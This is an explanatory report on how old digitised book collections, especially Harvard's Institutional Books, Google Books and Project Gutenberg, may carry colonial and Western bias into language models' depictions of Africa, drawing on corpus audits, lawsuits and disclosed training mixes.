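# Western bias from historical book corpora in language model training, and its effect on how African people and cultures are represented

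## How old books could shape what a language model says about Africa

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write from very large amounts of existing text, including digitised books. The books that developers can use with the least legal trouble are old, and most come from European and North American publishers and libraries. Many were written while European states were conquering and governing Africa, and their prose reflects this. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), which tested models against passages from books of 1905 to 1914, notes that descriptions of non-European places in that period tend to slide into racial generalisation. The worry is that a model trained partly on such books will repeat a dated, Western picture of African people and cultures.

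The strong form of the worry is that language models inherit their view of Africa from what the Congolese philosopher V. Y. Mudimbe called the "colonial library". Prabhu (2025), in *Mudimbe's Library*, explains that the term covers the mass of missionary, ethnographic, governmental and Western historical writing that colonialism produced. Mudimbe's main concern, more than insulting passages, was that these texts drew on one another for centuries and built up a shared idea of Africa, which limited what later writers, including African writers, could think about the continent. Yeku (2026) applies this argument to AI in *My Unpackable Library*, a keynote to librarians of African collections, and says that systems built on data descended from the colonial library naturally produce a one-sided story of Africa. Garner (2025), in *Leapfrogging literacy?*, an opinion piece from Kigali, more bluntly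 describes the models' source as a written history dominated by white men's voices.

In the weak form of the claim, old books are one source of skew among several, and perhaps a minor one. In *What AI chatbots really think about Africa*, written for the advocacy group Africa No Filter, Makura (2025) lists factors that don't depend on Victorian books: poor digital infrastructure, slow digitisation, strong oral traditions, more than 2,000 languages, and the small share of English Wikipedia articles about Africa (under 3%). Recent scholarship is skewed as well. *Africa-Papers* (2026), which presents a corpus of African academic writing, puts the work of African researchers and journals at less than 0.5% of the academic text in training sets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, attributes uneven performance to the Western origin of most training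 data in general. It cites one study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

### How a model takes in a book

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network. Over weeks or months, these adjustments build up patterns of tone and attitude as well as fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that can produce new verse in the style of nineteenth-century romantic English poetry after processing enough of it. In the same way, a model trained on enough nineteenth-century travel writing could learn how those writers described an African town.

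Developers measure training sets in tokens, which are pieces of text, usually short words or parts of words. An average volume in Harvard's scanned collection has 367 pages and about 230,000 tokens. Large training sets contain trillions of tokens.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward the answers that people prefer and penalise the ones they dislike. This shapes the model's tone, its refusals and the values it states. Most of a model's information comes from pretraining, so post-training probably works better for stopping a model from insulting people than for teaching it the history of the Mali Empire.

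### Google Books and the public domain

In 2004 Google announced that it would digitise millions of volumes from Harvard, Stanford, Michigan, the New York Public Library and Oxford for its Google Books project. Later partners included Keio University in Japan and Mysore University in India, but most were again European or American. El Louadi (2024), in *On the Preservation of Africa's Cultural Heritage*, argues that a library made this way was bound to be mainly Anglo-Saxon. By 2011 Google Books held titles in 430 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and almost half the titles were in English. El Louadi sees the same dominance in the datasets behind today's language models, but this similarity does not prove that those datasets include text from Google Books.

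Scanning operators photograph each page, and optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the image into text, with errors. Anyone may copy a book that is in the public domain (no longer protected by copyright), and Google lets readers see the whole text, according to its *About the Library Project*. In the United States, public domain books are mostly those published more than 95 years ago. Google generally shows only snippets of other library books.

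Google's partner libraries can also get their scans back. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe how a Harvard team retrieved its files from Google, checked each volume against a rights database shared by research libraries, and released nearly a million public-domain volumes with AI developers in mind, at first for non-commercial use. They warn users that the text contains racism and "colonial attitudes". They also say that the vast majority of the data shaping language models comes from the English-speaking web, which gives some support to the weak claim.

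### Five links between a printed page and a chatbot's answer

Five things have to happen for an old book to affect what a chatbot says about Africa, and a different kind of evidence is relevant to each.

1. Someone publishes the book, and a library acquires it, catalogues it and keeps it. The evidence is the history of publishing and of libraries.
2. Google or another project scans the library's copy. Audits of the scanned collections show which periods, places and languages they contain.
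3. A developer puts the scanned text into a training set. Here researchers depend largely on what developers disclose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds transparency about training data limited and inconsistent.
4. The model picks up patterns from the text during pretraining. Researchers can test this with an ablation, in which they remove or change part of the training data and compare the resulting models. They can also build a vintage model, one that learns only from text written before a chosen date.
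5. Some of those patterns survive post-training and turn up in answers. Tests of deployed models bear on this, above all when researchers can compare a model before and after post-training.

The strong claim needs all five. An audit can show that Harvard's collection favours European authors without showing that any given chatbot learned from it. Testing a chatbot can reveal a false or demeaning answer but cannot identify the text behind it. Training-data attribution methods are meant to trace such answers to their sources by estimating which training texts contributed to an output.

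There is decent evidence that language models can learn a period's attitudes from its books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model that drew 97.68% of its training text from the Harvard collection, and cautions that the model reflects one possible worldview of 1913 and may produce offensive content. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports that a small Polish model trained only on pre-1918 text, when prompted with the period phrase for "The Jewish question in Galicia", produced the stock hostile figure of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger version, prompted with a neutral news opening, produced a birth notice with no ethnic subject. Neither result concerns Africa, and both come from models trained almost entirely on old text, whereas a commercial chatbot is trained on old text mixed with a great deal else.

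If influence depended only on share of the training data, old books would have little once mixed with modern text. Harvard's release of about 242 billion tokens would make up less than 3% of a ten-trillion-token training set. But the share within a topic may matter more than the overall share. A training set may hold millions of modern pages about London and only a handful about a particular town in northern Ghana, so a district officer's memoir from 1905 could be a large part of the text about that town. Makura similarly argues that AI systems lean on old narratives where information about Africa is scarce. This is the best argument for the strong claim, but it remains a prediction. Testing it would require an ablation that looks specifically at thinly documented African subjects.

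### What never reached the library shelf

Much African knowledge drops out before anyone scans anything. A good deal of it passed by word of mouth, and librarians had firm ideas about where such material belonged. Harris (2025), in *AI and African Literary Studies*, describes how nineteenth-century library science drew a line between written literature, which it tied to the book, and spoken forms such as folk tales, epics, praise poetry and proverbs, which it left to anthropology and ethnography. So an African epic that did get into an old book is likely to sit in some European collector's volume, as a specimen of custom. (Africa had writing too, of course. Scribes in Ethiopia and the Sahel left large manuscript collections, but a corpus of printed books mostly misses those as well.)

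Yeku argues that under colonial policy, archives were built to serve extraction rather than the communities they described, and that this determined what counted as knowledge worth preserving. Many collections of African-language material remain undigitised, so language models cannot learn from them.

African authors were in print by the late nineteenth century, but according to Harris their work appeared mainly in newspapers and pamphlets, which libraries were less likely to keep than books. Far less was printed in African languages than in European ones. Most published African writing dates from after the middle of the twentieth century, and almost all of it is still in copyright. *Things Fall Apart*, a 1958 novel by the Nigerian writer Chinua Achebe, stays in copyright in the United States into the 2050s. Old books are convenient for developers because their copyright has expired, but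 the copyright cutoff falls shortly before African authors began publishing books in large numbers.

This account rests more on history and professional experience than on counts, but Harris did count the authors published in the South African literary magazine *Staffrider* between 1978 and 1993. Only 146 of the 713 had an entry in Wikidata or in the international file that links the author records of national libraries. South African writers are better catalogued than those of most African countries, so coverage elsewhere on the continent is probably worse. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) argues that the internet has the same problem, because data from marginalised groups are less likely to survive in digital form.

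### Omission, stereotyping, and who counts as African

Gaps in the record and slanted records can cause different failures. Omission means that a model has or gives little information about a people or place. For *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Qadri, Davani and colleagues asked a model which city to visit for a given interest, such as art or museums. None of the 280 recommendations they collected named a city in West, Central or East Africa.

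Stereotyping means describing a people through fixed and often demeaning generalisations. *Insidious by Design* (2026) had four models complete stories about characters with different names. When the name was Black African, the stories tended to take place in a township or on the edge of a city. Townships are areas where South Africa's apartheid government confined people who were not white.

Old books could contribute to both failures, to the first because they include no African authors and to the second because they include many European authors writing about Africa. Qadri and colleagues note that one-sided model output resembles the writing of early twentieth-century colonists, academics and missionaries. But a book from 1900 could hardly have taught a model to associate Black South Africans with apartheid townships, since apartheid became government policy in 1948. Models must have learned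 that association mostly from more recent text. The same is probably true of the coups that Makura's team found among the African news events chatbots brought up most, since coups in Africa mostly happened after independence.

Both of these examples concern people in Africa, whereas many studies of racial bias in language models concern only African Americans. Those studies test, for instance, how a model responds to names or dialect common among Black Americans, and their results are a poor guide to how it describes Yoruba or Kikuyu people. The old books also differ, since writing about African Americans came out of slavery and segregation, while writing about Africans came largely out of exploration, missions and colonial rule. Resources specific to the continent are beginning to appear, such as *SAFARI* (2026), a dataset of stereotypes in sub-Saharan Africa compiled with community involvement.

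Even evidence produced in Africa can come mostly from one country. When Harris searched a large international database for dissertations on African literature, 815 came from African universities, and 758 of those were from South Africa.

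## What the scanned book collections contain

The best figures on what a scanned library contains come from Harvard. Google's records list 1,075,899 volumes from Harvard's shelves, and Cargnelutti and colleagues downloaded files for 1,004,977 of them. They suspect that Google never scanned many of the rest. After they checked rights with HathiTrust, a digital library shared by research libraries, and dropped volumes without usable text, 983,004 remained. These make up Institutional Books 1.0, which contains 242 billion tokens.

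Most of the team's counts cover the full list, which includes about 71,000 entries with no text, rather than just the released part. The team considers the released part largely representative of the full list, which seems fair, since it makes up 91% of it.

### Dates

The dates come from Harvard's catalogue records. The team discarded dates with missing digits, such as "18uu" for an unknown year in the 1800s. They also excluded periodicals, whose dates tend to cover the title's whole run rather than the year of a single volume. This left 729,604 volumes with a usable date, 68% of the list.

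| Period of publication | Volumes | Share of dated volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1820 | 31,680 | 4.3% |
| 1820–1879 | 257,101 | 35.2% |
| 1880–1919 | 393,878 | 54.0% |
| 1920–1959 | 35,184 | 4.8% |
| 1960 and later | 11,761 | 1.6% |

The hundred years from 1820 account for 650,979 volumes, or 89% of those with a date. Cargnelutti and colleagues give about 61% for the same volumes because they divide by the whole list, including undated entries. The true share would be 61% if every undated volume came from some other period and 93% if they all came from these hundred years. It is probably closer to 93%, because most of the undated volumes are out of copyright too.

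The decade with the most volumes is 1900 to 1909, with 131,338. More than half of the dated volumes come from the 1880s to the 1910s, when European states partitioned Africa and set up colonial governments there. Only 1.6% come from the decades since 1960, when many African states became independent. That figure probably overstates how much recent writing a developer gets, because a catalogue date can be that of a reprint and the count includes volumes still in copyright, which the team held back.

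### Languages

The language figures come from two sources. The catalogue gives each volume a single main language, while a detection program identified the language of the text in chunks of up to 768 characters, so a French book full of Latin quotations would count partly as Latin. The two methods nearly agree on whole volumes. English is the main language of about 47% of volumes and makes up 44% of the tokens. German accounts for 17% of the tokens and French for 14%, and no other language reaches 5%.

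English, French, German, Portuguese, Italian, Spanish and Dutch, the main languages of the European states that held African colonies, make up 83% of the tokens. This figure doesn't measure how much of the text is colonial writing, since much of the English presumably comes from American publishers who had nothing to do with Africa.

No sub-Saharan African language is among the top 30 by volume in either the catalogue ranking or the detection ranking. The 30th language is Serbian in the catalogue ranking, with 848 volumes, and Ukrainian in the detection ranking, with 539, so every sub-Saharan language has fewer than that. Swahili, which has tens of millions of speakers, has at most a few hundred volumes, while Icelandic has over 2,300 with fewer than half a million speakers. Arabic is in the top 30, with about 3,300 volumes, but the count does not show how many are from Cairo rather than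 Beirut or Leiden.

*Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti et al., 2026), which presents a reprocessed version of the collection, reports 30 or more books in only 82 of about 250 languages. The languages processed include Swahili, Zulu, Xhosa, Igbo, Ganda and Tswana, but the paper does not give the number of books in each.

### The 539 million tokens of Nigerian Pidgin

The audit's table of tokens by detected language seems to contradict this. It puts Nigerian Pidgin in 25th place, with 539 million tokens, not far behind Welsh. If the figure were right, the collection would hold a large body of early West African writing. But Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language with a very large number of speakers today, was mainly a spoken language in the period these books cover.

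The count of 539 million Pidgin tokens is almost certainly an error. At the average volume length, that many tokens would fill some 2,300 volumes, yet Pidgin does not appear in either top 30 by volume. The text labeled as Pidgin must therefore be mostly scattered passages in books in other languages. Other entries in the same table are just as odd. The detector labeled 652 million tokens as Interlingua, an artificial language published in 1951, although only about 2% of the dated volumes are from 1950 or later. It labeled another 537 million as Mozarabic, the Romance speech of medieval Muslim Spain, of which very little writing survives. It also labeled more tokens as Scots than as Portuguese, though Portuguese has over 7,000 volumes and Scots is not in the top 30.

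The program's method suggests an explanation. It counts three-character sequences in a passage and picks the closest match among stored profiles of 414 languages. This works well on a clean page of English prose. In an index, a column of surnames or a badly scanned table, the counts no longer fit standard English, and the program may pick a close relative such as Scots or Nigerian Pidgin instead. It could similarly mistake damaged French, Italian or Latin for Interlingua, which takes most of its vocabulary from the Romance languages.

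Lowry-Duda and colleagues had a similar problem with a different program. Of the repeated paragraphs it labelled Danish, only 44% were in Danish books. Among those of 200 characters or more, the share was 87%. They blame the lower figure on lists of Roman numerals, table headers, citations and text that the OCR software had misread.

The conclusion that the Pidgin is misread text is inferred from the totals, and reading a sample of the passages would confirm or refute it. Until then, any total for African languages added up from the token table will be mostly noise. The same doubt applies to the audit's claims about rare languages in general, such as its count of 230 languages with more than a million tokens each.

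### Subjects

The audit does not report how many books are about Africa, and the one figure that appears to do so is misleading. Only 43% of the catalogue records had any subject heading, and the headings followed no consistent scheme. The team therefore matched the clearest headings to the 20 top classes of the Library of Congress classification, a shelving scheme common in American university libraries. They then trained a small language model to assign a class to every volume from its title, author, year and language.

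Language and literature is the largest class, with 24% of the list. Law makes up 13%, philosophy, psychology and religion together 12%, and science 11%. The only class with Africa in its name also covers world history and the history of Europe, Asia, Australia and New Zealand. It holds 7,839 volumes, or 0.7%.

The collection may contain more African and European history than the model's results suggest. The team matched only one heading, "World history", to the class that covers both, and the model learned the class from 511 examples filed under that heading. It could therefore have put a history of the Gold Coast in almost any class. The model agreed with the existing headings on 978 of 1,000 test records, but only eight of the test records belonged to this class, so its overall accuracy doesn't show how well it identifies such books. Cargnelutti and colleagues say that the score measures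 how well the model reproduces the catalogue's patterns, and that no librarian has reviewed the results volume by volume.

Books about Africa are probably spread over several classes. Explorers' accounts and ethnographies would tend to fall under geography and anthropology (25,386 volumes), missionary memoirs under religion, and grammars of African languages under language. A better count is possible because the Library of Congress scheme has a subclass for African history (DT), one level below the classes the team used.

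The 20 most common headings in Harvard's own records include law reports, botany, theology and railroads, but none is specific to Africa. Most of the collection probably contains little or nothing about the continent, so its effect on what a model learns about Africa would come from a much smaller set of books. The audit does not establish the size of that set.

### Why free books are old books

These collections are old mainly because of copyright. The term in the United States is 95 years, so another year's books enter the public domain each January. Books from 1930 entered at the start of 2026, and those from 1960 will follow in 2056. The newest books in the public domain therefore currently date from a time when European states still ruled nearly all of Africa.

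The public-domain cutoff did not move for two decades. A 1998 law extended copyright terms, so books from 1923 did not enter the public domain until January 2019 (Gerlach and Font-Clos, 2018, *A standardized Project Gutenberg corpus for statistical analysis of natural language*). Google began scanning at Harvard in 2006, during this freeze, so the number of Harvard volumes falls from 66,737 for the 1910s to 22,601 for the 1920s and 4,960 for the 1930s. Lowry-Duda and colleagues add that the volumes from after the cutoff do not represent everything published in those years. Many are probably special cases, such as United States government documents, which were never under copyright.

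Copyright does not fully explain the fall in the number of volumes, though. The number already halves between the 1900s and the 1910s, even though every American book from the 1910s was out of copyright when the scanning began. The First World War may account for part of the fall. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2017) shows that the amount of English text in Google's wider collection dips during both world wars.

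### The wider Google Books corpus

Harvard's volumes are a small part of what Google has scanned. In 2009 Google released a data set based on over 5 million books, which it had picked from 15 million scans for the quality of their OCR and catalogue data. A second version in 2012 drew on 8 million books. Both versions contain counts of words and short phrases by year, rather than the books themselves. About 70% of the words in the first version are English. The rest are in Spanish, French, German, Russian, Chinese and Hebrew. The second version added Italian, but neither has a separate set for any African language.

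Pechenick and colleagues object to researchers using these counts as a record of culture. Most of the books came from university libraries, and a library in principle holds one copy of each book, whether ten people read it or ten million. The name "Frodo" appears in the fiction data in the mid-1950s, when Tolkien's novels came out, and then mostly declines, although readers kept buying the novels. A prolific author can shift the counts without having many readers. By the same logic, a district commissioner's memoir that sold a few hundred copies counts as much as a popular novel of the same length. The corpus is a better record of what publishers printed and libraries acquired than of what people believed.

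Their other objection concerns the kind of book. To find out how the corpus changed, they compared the word frequencies of different decades using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two frequency distributions P and Q, with M as their average, it is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)], where H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the share of word i, and H is Shannon's entropy, the average number of bits per word in an efficient encoding. The divergence is 0 when the two decades use every word equally often and 1 when they have no words in common. It is also the sum of each word's contribution, so the researchers could list the words responsible for each change.

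In the later twentieth century, many of those words came from academic writing. References to particular years increased, as they would in a corpus with more and more citations. In the 1960s "Figure", capitalised as in a caption, became more common than "figure". Among the English sets, only the 2012 version of English fiction was largely unaffected.

Google Books can mislead anyone tracing how writing about Africa changed after independence. A shift in the words that surround "Africa" could reflect a change in attitudes or just more journal articles in the collection. There is no easy way to check, because Google left titles and authors out of the public data over copyright concerns. Nobody can use that data to count how many of the books came from Lagos or how many are about Nigeria.

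### Project Gutenberg and the British Library

Two smaller collections have a similar makeup. One is Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books that volunteers have been building since 1971. In July 2018 Gerlach and Font-Clos downloaded every book in it that they could process, 55,905 books with about 3 billion words. Its records lack publication dates, so they estimated the dates by counting each book towards every year in which its author was alive and over 20. By this rough method, most of the books date from around 1900.

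Project Gutenberg's books are less varied in language than Harvard's. English accounts for 81% of them, and only 13 other languages have more than 100 books each. The researchers' chart of 22 languages includes Esperanto and Welsh but no African language. Finnish ranks third, after English and French, with 1,903 books. It has about five million speakers, so its rank is probably due more to a few keen volunteers than to the size of its literature. If so, a modest effort could do the same for Swahili or Yoruba, limited by how many old books in those languages there are to upload.

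The subjects also reflect the volunteers' taste. The largest of the themed "bookshelves" into which they sort the collection is science fiction, with 1,341 books. The bookshelf for *Punch*, a British humour magazine, has 493, and the one for slavery has 94.

The British Library's set is older still. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, describes the set as 49,455 digitised books from about 1510 to about 1900. Of its 14 million text records, 98.4% date from the 1800s. A model trained only on these books would have material on the explorers and early missions in Africa, but almost none on the colonial administrations that followed.

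### Where the books came from, and who wrote them

The easiest way to test the claim that these books are Western would be to count them by place of publication or by the author's origin. Cargnelutti and colleagues give neither count, and their data set has no field for place of publication. For Project Gutenberg, Gerlach and Font-Clos collected authors' names and years of birth and death, but not where the authors lived. The British Library files have fields for the place and country of publication. The TensorFlow documentation gives no totals for these fields, but anyone who downloads the data set could count the entries.

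The Harvard count would not be hard to make either. The standard library record has a code for the place of publication near the date and language, which the team already extracted. Many of the released volumes also have identifiers that researchers could use to find them in other catalogues.

So far, the closest available figure for where the books were published comes from a rights code. HathiTrust lists 196,171 of the Harvard volumes, 18%, as public domain in the United States but not necessarily elsewhere, which usually means that the publisher was foreign. The code doesn't distinguish books published in London from those published in Cape Town, and older foreign books generally have the code for public domain worldwide instead.

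Counting authors by origin is harder. Samuel Johnson, a Yoruba clergyman, finished *The History of the Yorubas* in 1897, and a London publisher brought it out in 1921. A count by place of publication would classify it as a British book. A program that guessed origins from names would also get it wrong, and might confuse Johnson with the English lexicographer of the same name. Other African authors also had European names and London publishers, so an automatic count would miss some of them. But they were few compared with European authors, and correcting for them would not change the overall result.

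The scanned books almost certainly come mostly from European and North American presses. The evidence is indirect and comes from the books' languages, their dates, and the history of the libraries that bought them.

### The case for using library books anyway

Cargnelutti and colleagues, who built the Harvard release, see it as a remedy for training data that comes mostly from the English-speaking web. They argue that library collections widen the range of sources and make it possible to trace a text back to a physical book. More than half of the tokens are in languages other than English. They count 45 languages with over 100 million tokens each, and point out that even a few million can make a real difference to a model in a language with little other text. Lowry-Duda and colleagues complain that developers often filter for English only, which here would throw away half the collection.

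The argument is sound for Latin, Hebrew, Welsh or Icelandic, but it holds on a much smaller scale for African languages. Thirty average volumes contain about 7 million tokens, enough to be useful by the team's own standard, but most of the 250 or so languages have fewer than 30 volumes. Any African-language books in the collection probably came largely from mission presses, which published Bible translations, hymnals and school readers. A model trained on them would learn vocabulary and grammar along with the missionaries' choice of subjects. Developers would also have received the text in poor condition, because the 2025 release has cleaned-up text only for English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, and raw OCR for everything else.

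Old books in European languages add material about Africa from a period that the web covers thinly, including information that is hard to find elsewhere. A developer who adds them to a web-based training set gets more languages and more centuries, but very few additional African authors.

The same group makes a similar argument about pictures. In *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) extracted 22.6 million illustrations and other visual elements from the Harvard scans. They note that models that interpret images tend to reflect the visual culture of the present-day internet, and they hope historical images will help fill the gap. Among volumes with at least ten such elements, about 60% of the pictures come from English-language books, so this release is less varied in language than the text. An engraving of an African king by a London illustrator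 also has the same limits as the text it accompanies.

The Institutional Data Initiative, the group at Harvard Law School Library that publishes the collection, repeats the warning about racism and colonial attitudes on the download page. It also warns about the catalogue records. Librarians often copy descriptions from whoever created the material, and some titles and subject terms are themselves offensive or leave out important perspectives. These records affect training data as well as people browsing the catalogue, because developers use titles and subject headings to decide which books to keep.

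The group kept the text in its original form so that researchers can study it as a historical record, and tells users not to treat the books as a collection "constructed to give a balanced perspective on any topic".

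## What is known about old books in the training of deployed models

Scans like Harvard's can affect a chatbot only if its developer trains on them or on other copies of the same books. Developers used to publish lists of their training sources, and a few of those lists include old books. Since about 2023, the leading companies have published very little about their sources, and much of what outsiders have learned comes from lawsuits.

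### From self-published romances to Project Gutenberg

BookCorpus, the first widely used book dataset, contained recent fiction. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT collected it in 2014, and OpenAI's early GPT models and Google's BERT were both trained on it. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the original files and found only 7,185 different books among the 11,038. All were free, self-published e-books from Smashwords, a website that opened in 2008. About 26% were romances, and vampire stories outnumbered historical fiction by more than three to one. BookCorpus was therefore not a route by which Victorian explorers' writing about Africa entered BERT's training data.

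Public-domain books from Project Gutenberg are confirmed to be in the training data of some well-known models, but they make up a small share of it. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released PG-19, a set of 28,752 Gutenberg books published before 1919, for research on models that handle long texts. The research group EleutherAI included PG-19 in the Pile, an open training set released in 2020, and weighted it so that its text would be used about two and a half times in training. With that weighting, PG-19 made up about 2% of the mix. Meta's first LLaMA model, from 2023, drew 4.5% of its training text from books, a figure that combines Project Gutenberg with a much larger pirated collection of mostly recent titles.

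### Gopher's four million books

DeepMind used far more books for Gopher, a large model it trained in 2020. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) lists a books subset of 4 million documents and 560 billion tokens, more than twice the size of the Harvard release. The books date from 1500 to 2008. DeepMind trained Gopher on only 300 billion of the 2.35 trillion tokens it had collected, and took 27% of the 300 billion from books. That comes to about 81 billion tokens, or a seventh of the books subset.

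Gopher was trained on about a seventh of the text in its book collection, taken as passages rather than whole books. The training procedure picked a book at random and cut out a passage of about 30,000 characters, or some 7,000 tokens. The 81 billion tokens of book text used in training make about 11 million such passages, an average of two or three for each of the 4 million books. Most of the books, including old ones, must therefore have contributed some text.

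Rae and colleagues give the first and last publication years of the books but no breakdown, so the number of old books is unknown. A set that runs from 1500 to 2008 could be mostly Victorian or mostly from the 1990s, so the 27% is only an upper limit on the share of old books in the training data. They also don't name the source of the books. Google Books is the obvious guess, given the number of volumes and DeepMind's owner, but the paper describes the training data in general as publicly available text, which would be an odd description of scans of books still in copyright.

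The team's filters would have affected African material unevenly. They removed documents that were not in English, so they would have dropped a Yoruba school reader but kept a British official's memoir of Yorubaland. The text-quality tests applied only to web pages, so they would not have excluded a book for bad OCR.

Rae and colleagues expected the training text to contain offensive material, "potentially in old books". They kept it because a model must be trained on abusive language to recognise it, and because filtering can introduce new biases against marginalised groups. They ran a toxicity classifier over samples of the text, and it scored 0.8% of passages as more likely toxic than not. This is weak reassurance about colonial writing, because a classifier designed to detect abuse would probably not flag a polite paragraph arguing that Africans needed European rule. The team's bias tests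 compared ten countries, and the only African one was Libya.

DeepMind used so many books because, of the seven mixes of sources it compared, the ones with more books did better on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts a missing word from a long passage of narrative. That result does not depend on the age of the books. DeepMind never released Gopher to the public, so the paper is good evidence that a major laboratory was willing to train on some old books, but much weaker evidence about any chatbot in use today.

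### Hachette v. Google

The closest thing to evidence about a current chatbot is a set of allegations in a lawsuit. On 10 July 2026, the publishers Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google in New York. In Hachette Book Group's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), they allege that Google trained its Gemini models on works it had received for Google Books and other services, and on pirated copies from the web. They also allege that in early 2023 Google's head of AI told staff to stop sharing information about training sources with the public.

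The publishers quote an internal Google statement that "using only public domain books" led to "lower performance on several benchmarks", as evidence that Google wanted copyrighted books. If the quotation is accurate, it also means that Google had public-domain books ready for training and had tried a model on them. It is unclear from the quoted passage which model this was, how many books it was trained on, or whether Google kept the old books in the mix once it added newer ones. Google probably did keep them, since they carried little legal risk and more text usually helps, but this is a guess.

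The evidence is narrower than the main charge. The internal warnings that the publishers quote, including one of "$10Bs-$100Bs in potential fines", concern Google Play Books, a shop that sells e-books supplied by publishers, and not the library scans. The publishers allege that Google used works from all these services for "early iterations" of Gemini. They define Gemini broadly enough to include LaMDA and PaLM, two older families of Google models, so the allegation could be true of a model from 2021 even if it is false of the one people use now.

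Some of their evidence is poor. They report that Gemini, when asked about a fantasy novel by N. K. Jemisin, confirmed that the book was in its training data. But models readily produce plausible statements about their own training without having any record of it. For the same reason, asking a chatbot whether it was trained on a particular explorer's memoirs does not show whether it was.

Google had not commented when The Next Web published *Publishers sue Google over Gemini AI training*. Its first move in court was to seek a transfer to California, where it has been fighting a similar suit by authors and artists since 2023. Judge Loretta Preska heard argument on the transfer on 8 October 2026 and reserved her decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026). The hearing did not address the publishers' allegations.

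In the California case, Google told the judge in February that it had acquired the books and images legitimately, according to Miller (2026) in *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) describes the judge wondering how to group the claims of people whose works might fall under different existing licences. These reports concern Google's right to the material and do not show which books it used or how old they were.

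A court filing by the California authors might have answered that, but its public copy is partly redacted. *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2025) divides the books partly by how Google acquired them. Two of the acquisition routes are blacked out, and only the category of pirated books is legible.

The publishers' account has also changed. Before suing in New York, they tried to join the California case, alleging in a draft filing that Google had started by downloading books from pirate sites and from behind paywalls. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a law blog, asked whether Google had really used pirate libraries when it had its own Google Books database. The New York complaint puts Google's own services first. The publishers may have learned more between the two filings, or they may have been partly guessing both times.

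Even a complete victory for the publishers would prove little about Victorian books. The publishers sue only on behalf of copyright owners whose books have an ISBN, the standard book number adopted around 1970, and were registered with the United States Copyright Office, usually within five years of publication. The California authors define their class in the same way. A travel book from 1890 has neither a copyright nor an ISBN, and many publishers in Lagos or Nairobi would have had no reason to register their books in the United States. The two lawsuits are therefore mostly about European and American publishing of the past half-century, which is a possible source of Western bias separate from old books.

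### The books Anthropic bought

In a June 2025 ruling in a lawsuit against Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, Judge William Alsup described how the company had bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic kept the files in a central library and chose sets of books from it for training. The judge held that scanning the purchased copies and training on books were both lawful under American copyright law.

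The judge took a different view of the pirated copies that Anthropic had also collected. JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025) reports that in July he allowed authors to sue as a group over downloads from two pirate libraries. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* calls this "Napster-style downloading of millions of works", a reference to the music-sharing service of the late 1990s. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

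None of this establishes how old the books were. Second-hand books sold by the million are probably mostly from recent decades, because those books were printed in large numbers and are still in circulation. Pirate libraries also concentrate on books people want to read or study now. Both collections could easily have included old books, but not in the same proportions as Harvard's library.

The ruling also weakens one part of the case against old books, the premise that developers use them to avoid legal trouble. A company with enough money can now buy a modern book, scan it and train on it with some legal support, though a higher court could disagree. Public-domain books appeal more to universities, small companies and anyone who wants to publish the training set, since buying a book doesn't give the buyer the right to distribute its text.

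### Open models that publish their sources

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group in Seattle, published the full training mix for its open model Olmo 3 in late 2025. The mix has about 6 trillion tokens. Roughly three-quarters come from web pages, and most of the rest come from academic PDFs, computer code and mathematics. The mix has no separate source of books, old or new.

Developers who use only freely usable text rely much more on old material. More than 40% of the text in Common Corpus, a collection of about 2 trillion tokens from the French company Pleias, comes from out-of-copyright books, newspapers and similar cultural sources. The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, includes some 300,000 public-domain books, and the group trained two small models called Comma on it. These models were certainly trained on old books, but they have far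 fewer users than ChatGPT or Gemini.

Old books can still enter a training mix that has no books category. The Hachette publishers point out that C4, a filtered set of web pages that Google assembled, contains text from pirate libraries and from Scribd, a subscription library that they call C4's third-largest source. A web crawl that picks up books their owners try to protect almost certainly also picks up old books that anyone may post. Nobody has published a count of these old books, and they would appear in the training mix as web text.

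### How large the share could be

The disclosed totals allow a rough estimate of how much of a model's reading one large library could supply. Let B be the number of tokens in the old books, w the number of times the model reads them, and R the number of tokens in everything else it reads. The share of old books is then

wB / (wB + R).

B is the 242 billion tokens of the Harvard release. R is 6 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, the 14.8 trillion that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, and the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen3 in 2025. The calculation is hypothetical. It assumes that each developer added the Harvard books to its existing mix, which none of them has announced.

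| Everything else (R) | Books read once (w = 1) | Books read four times (w = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion tokens, as for Olmo 3 | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| 14.8 trillion, as for DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| 36 trillion, as for Qwen3 | 0.7% | 2.6% |

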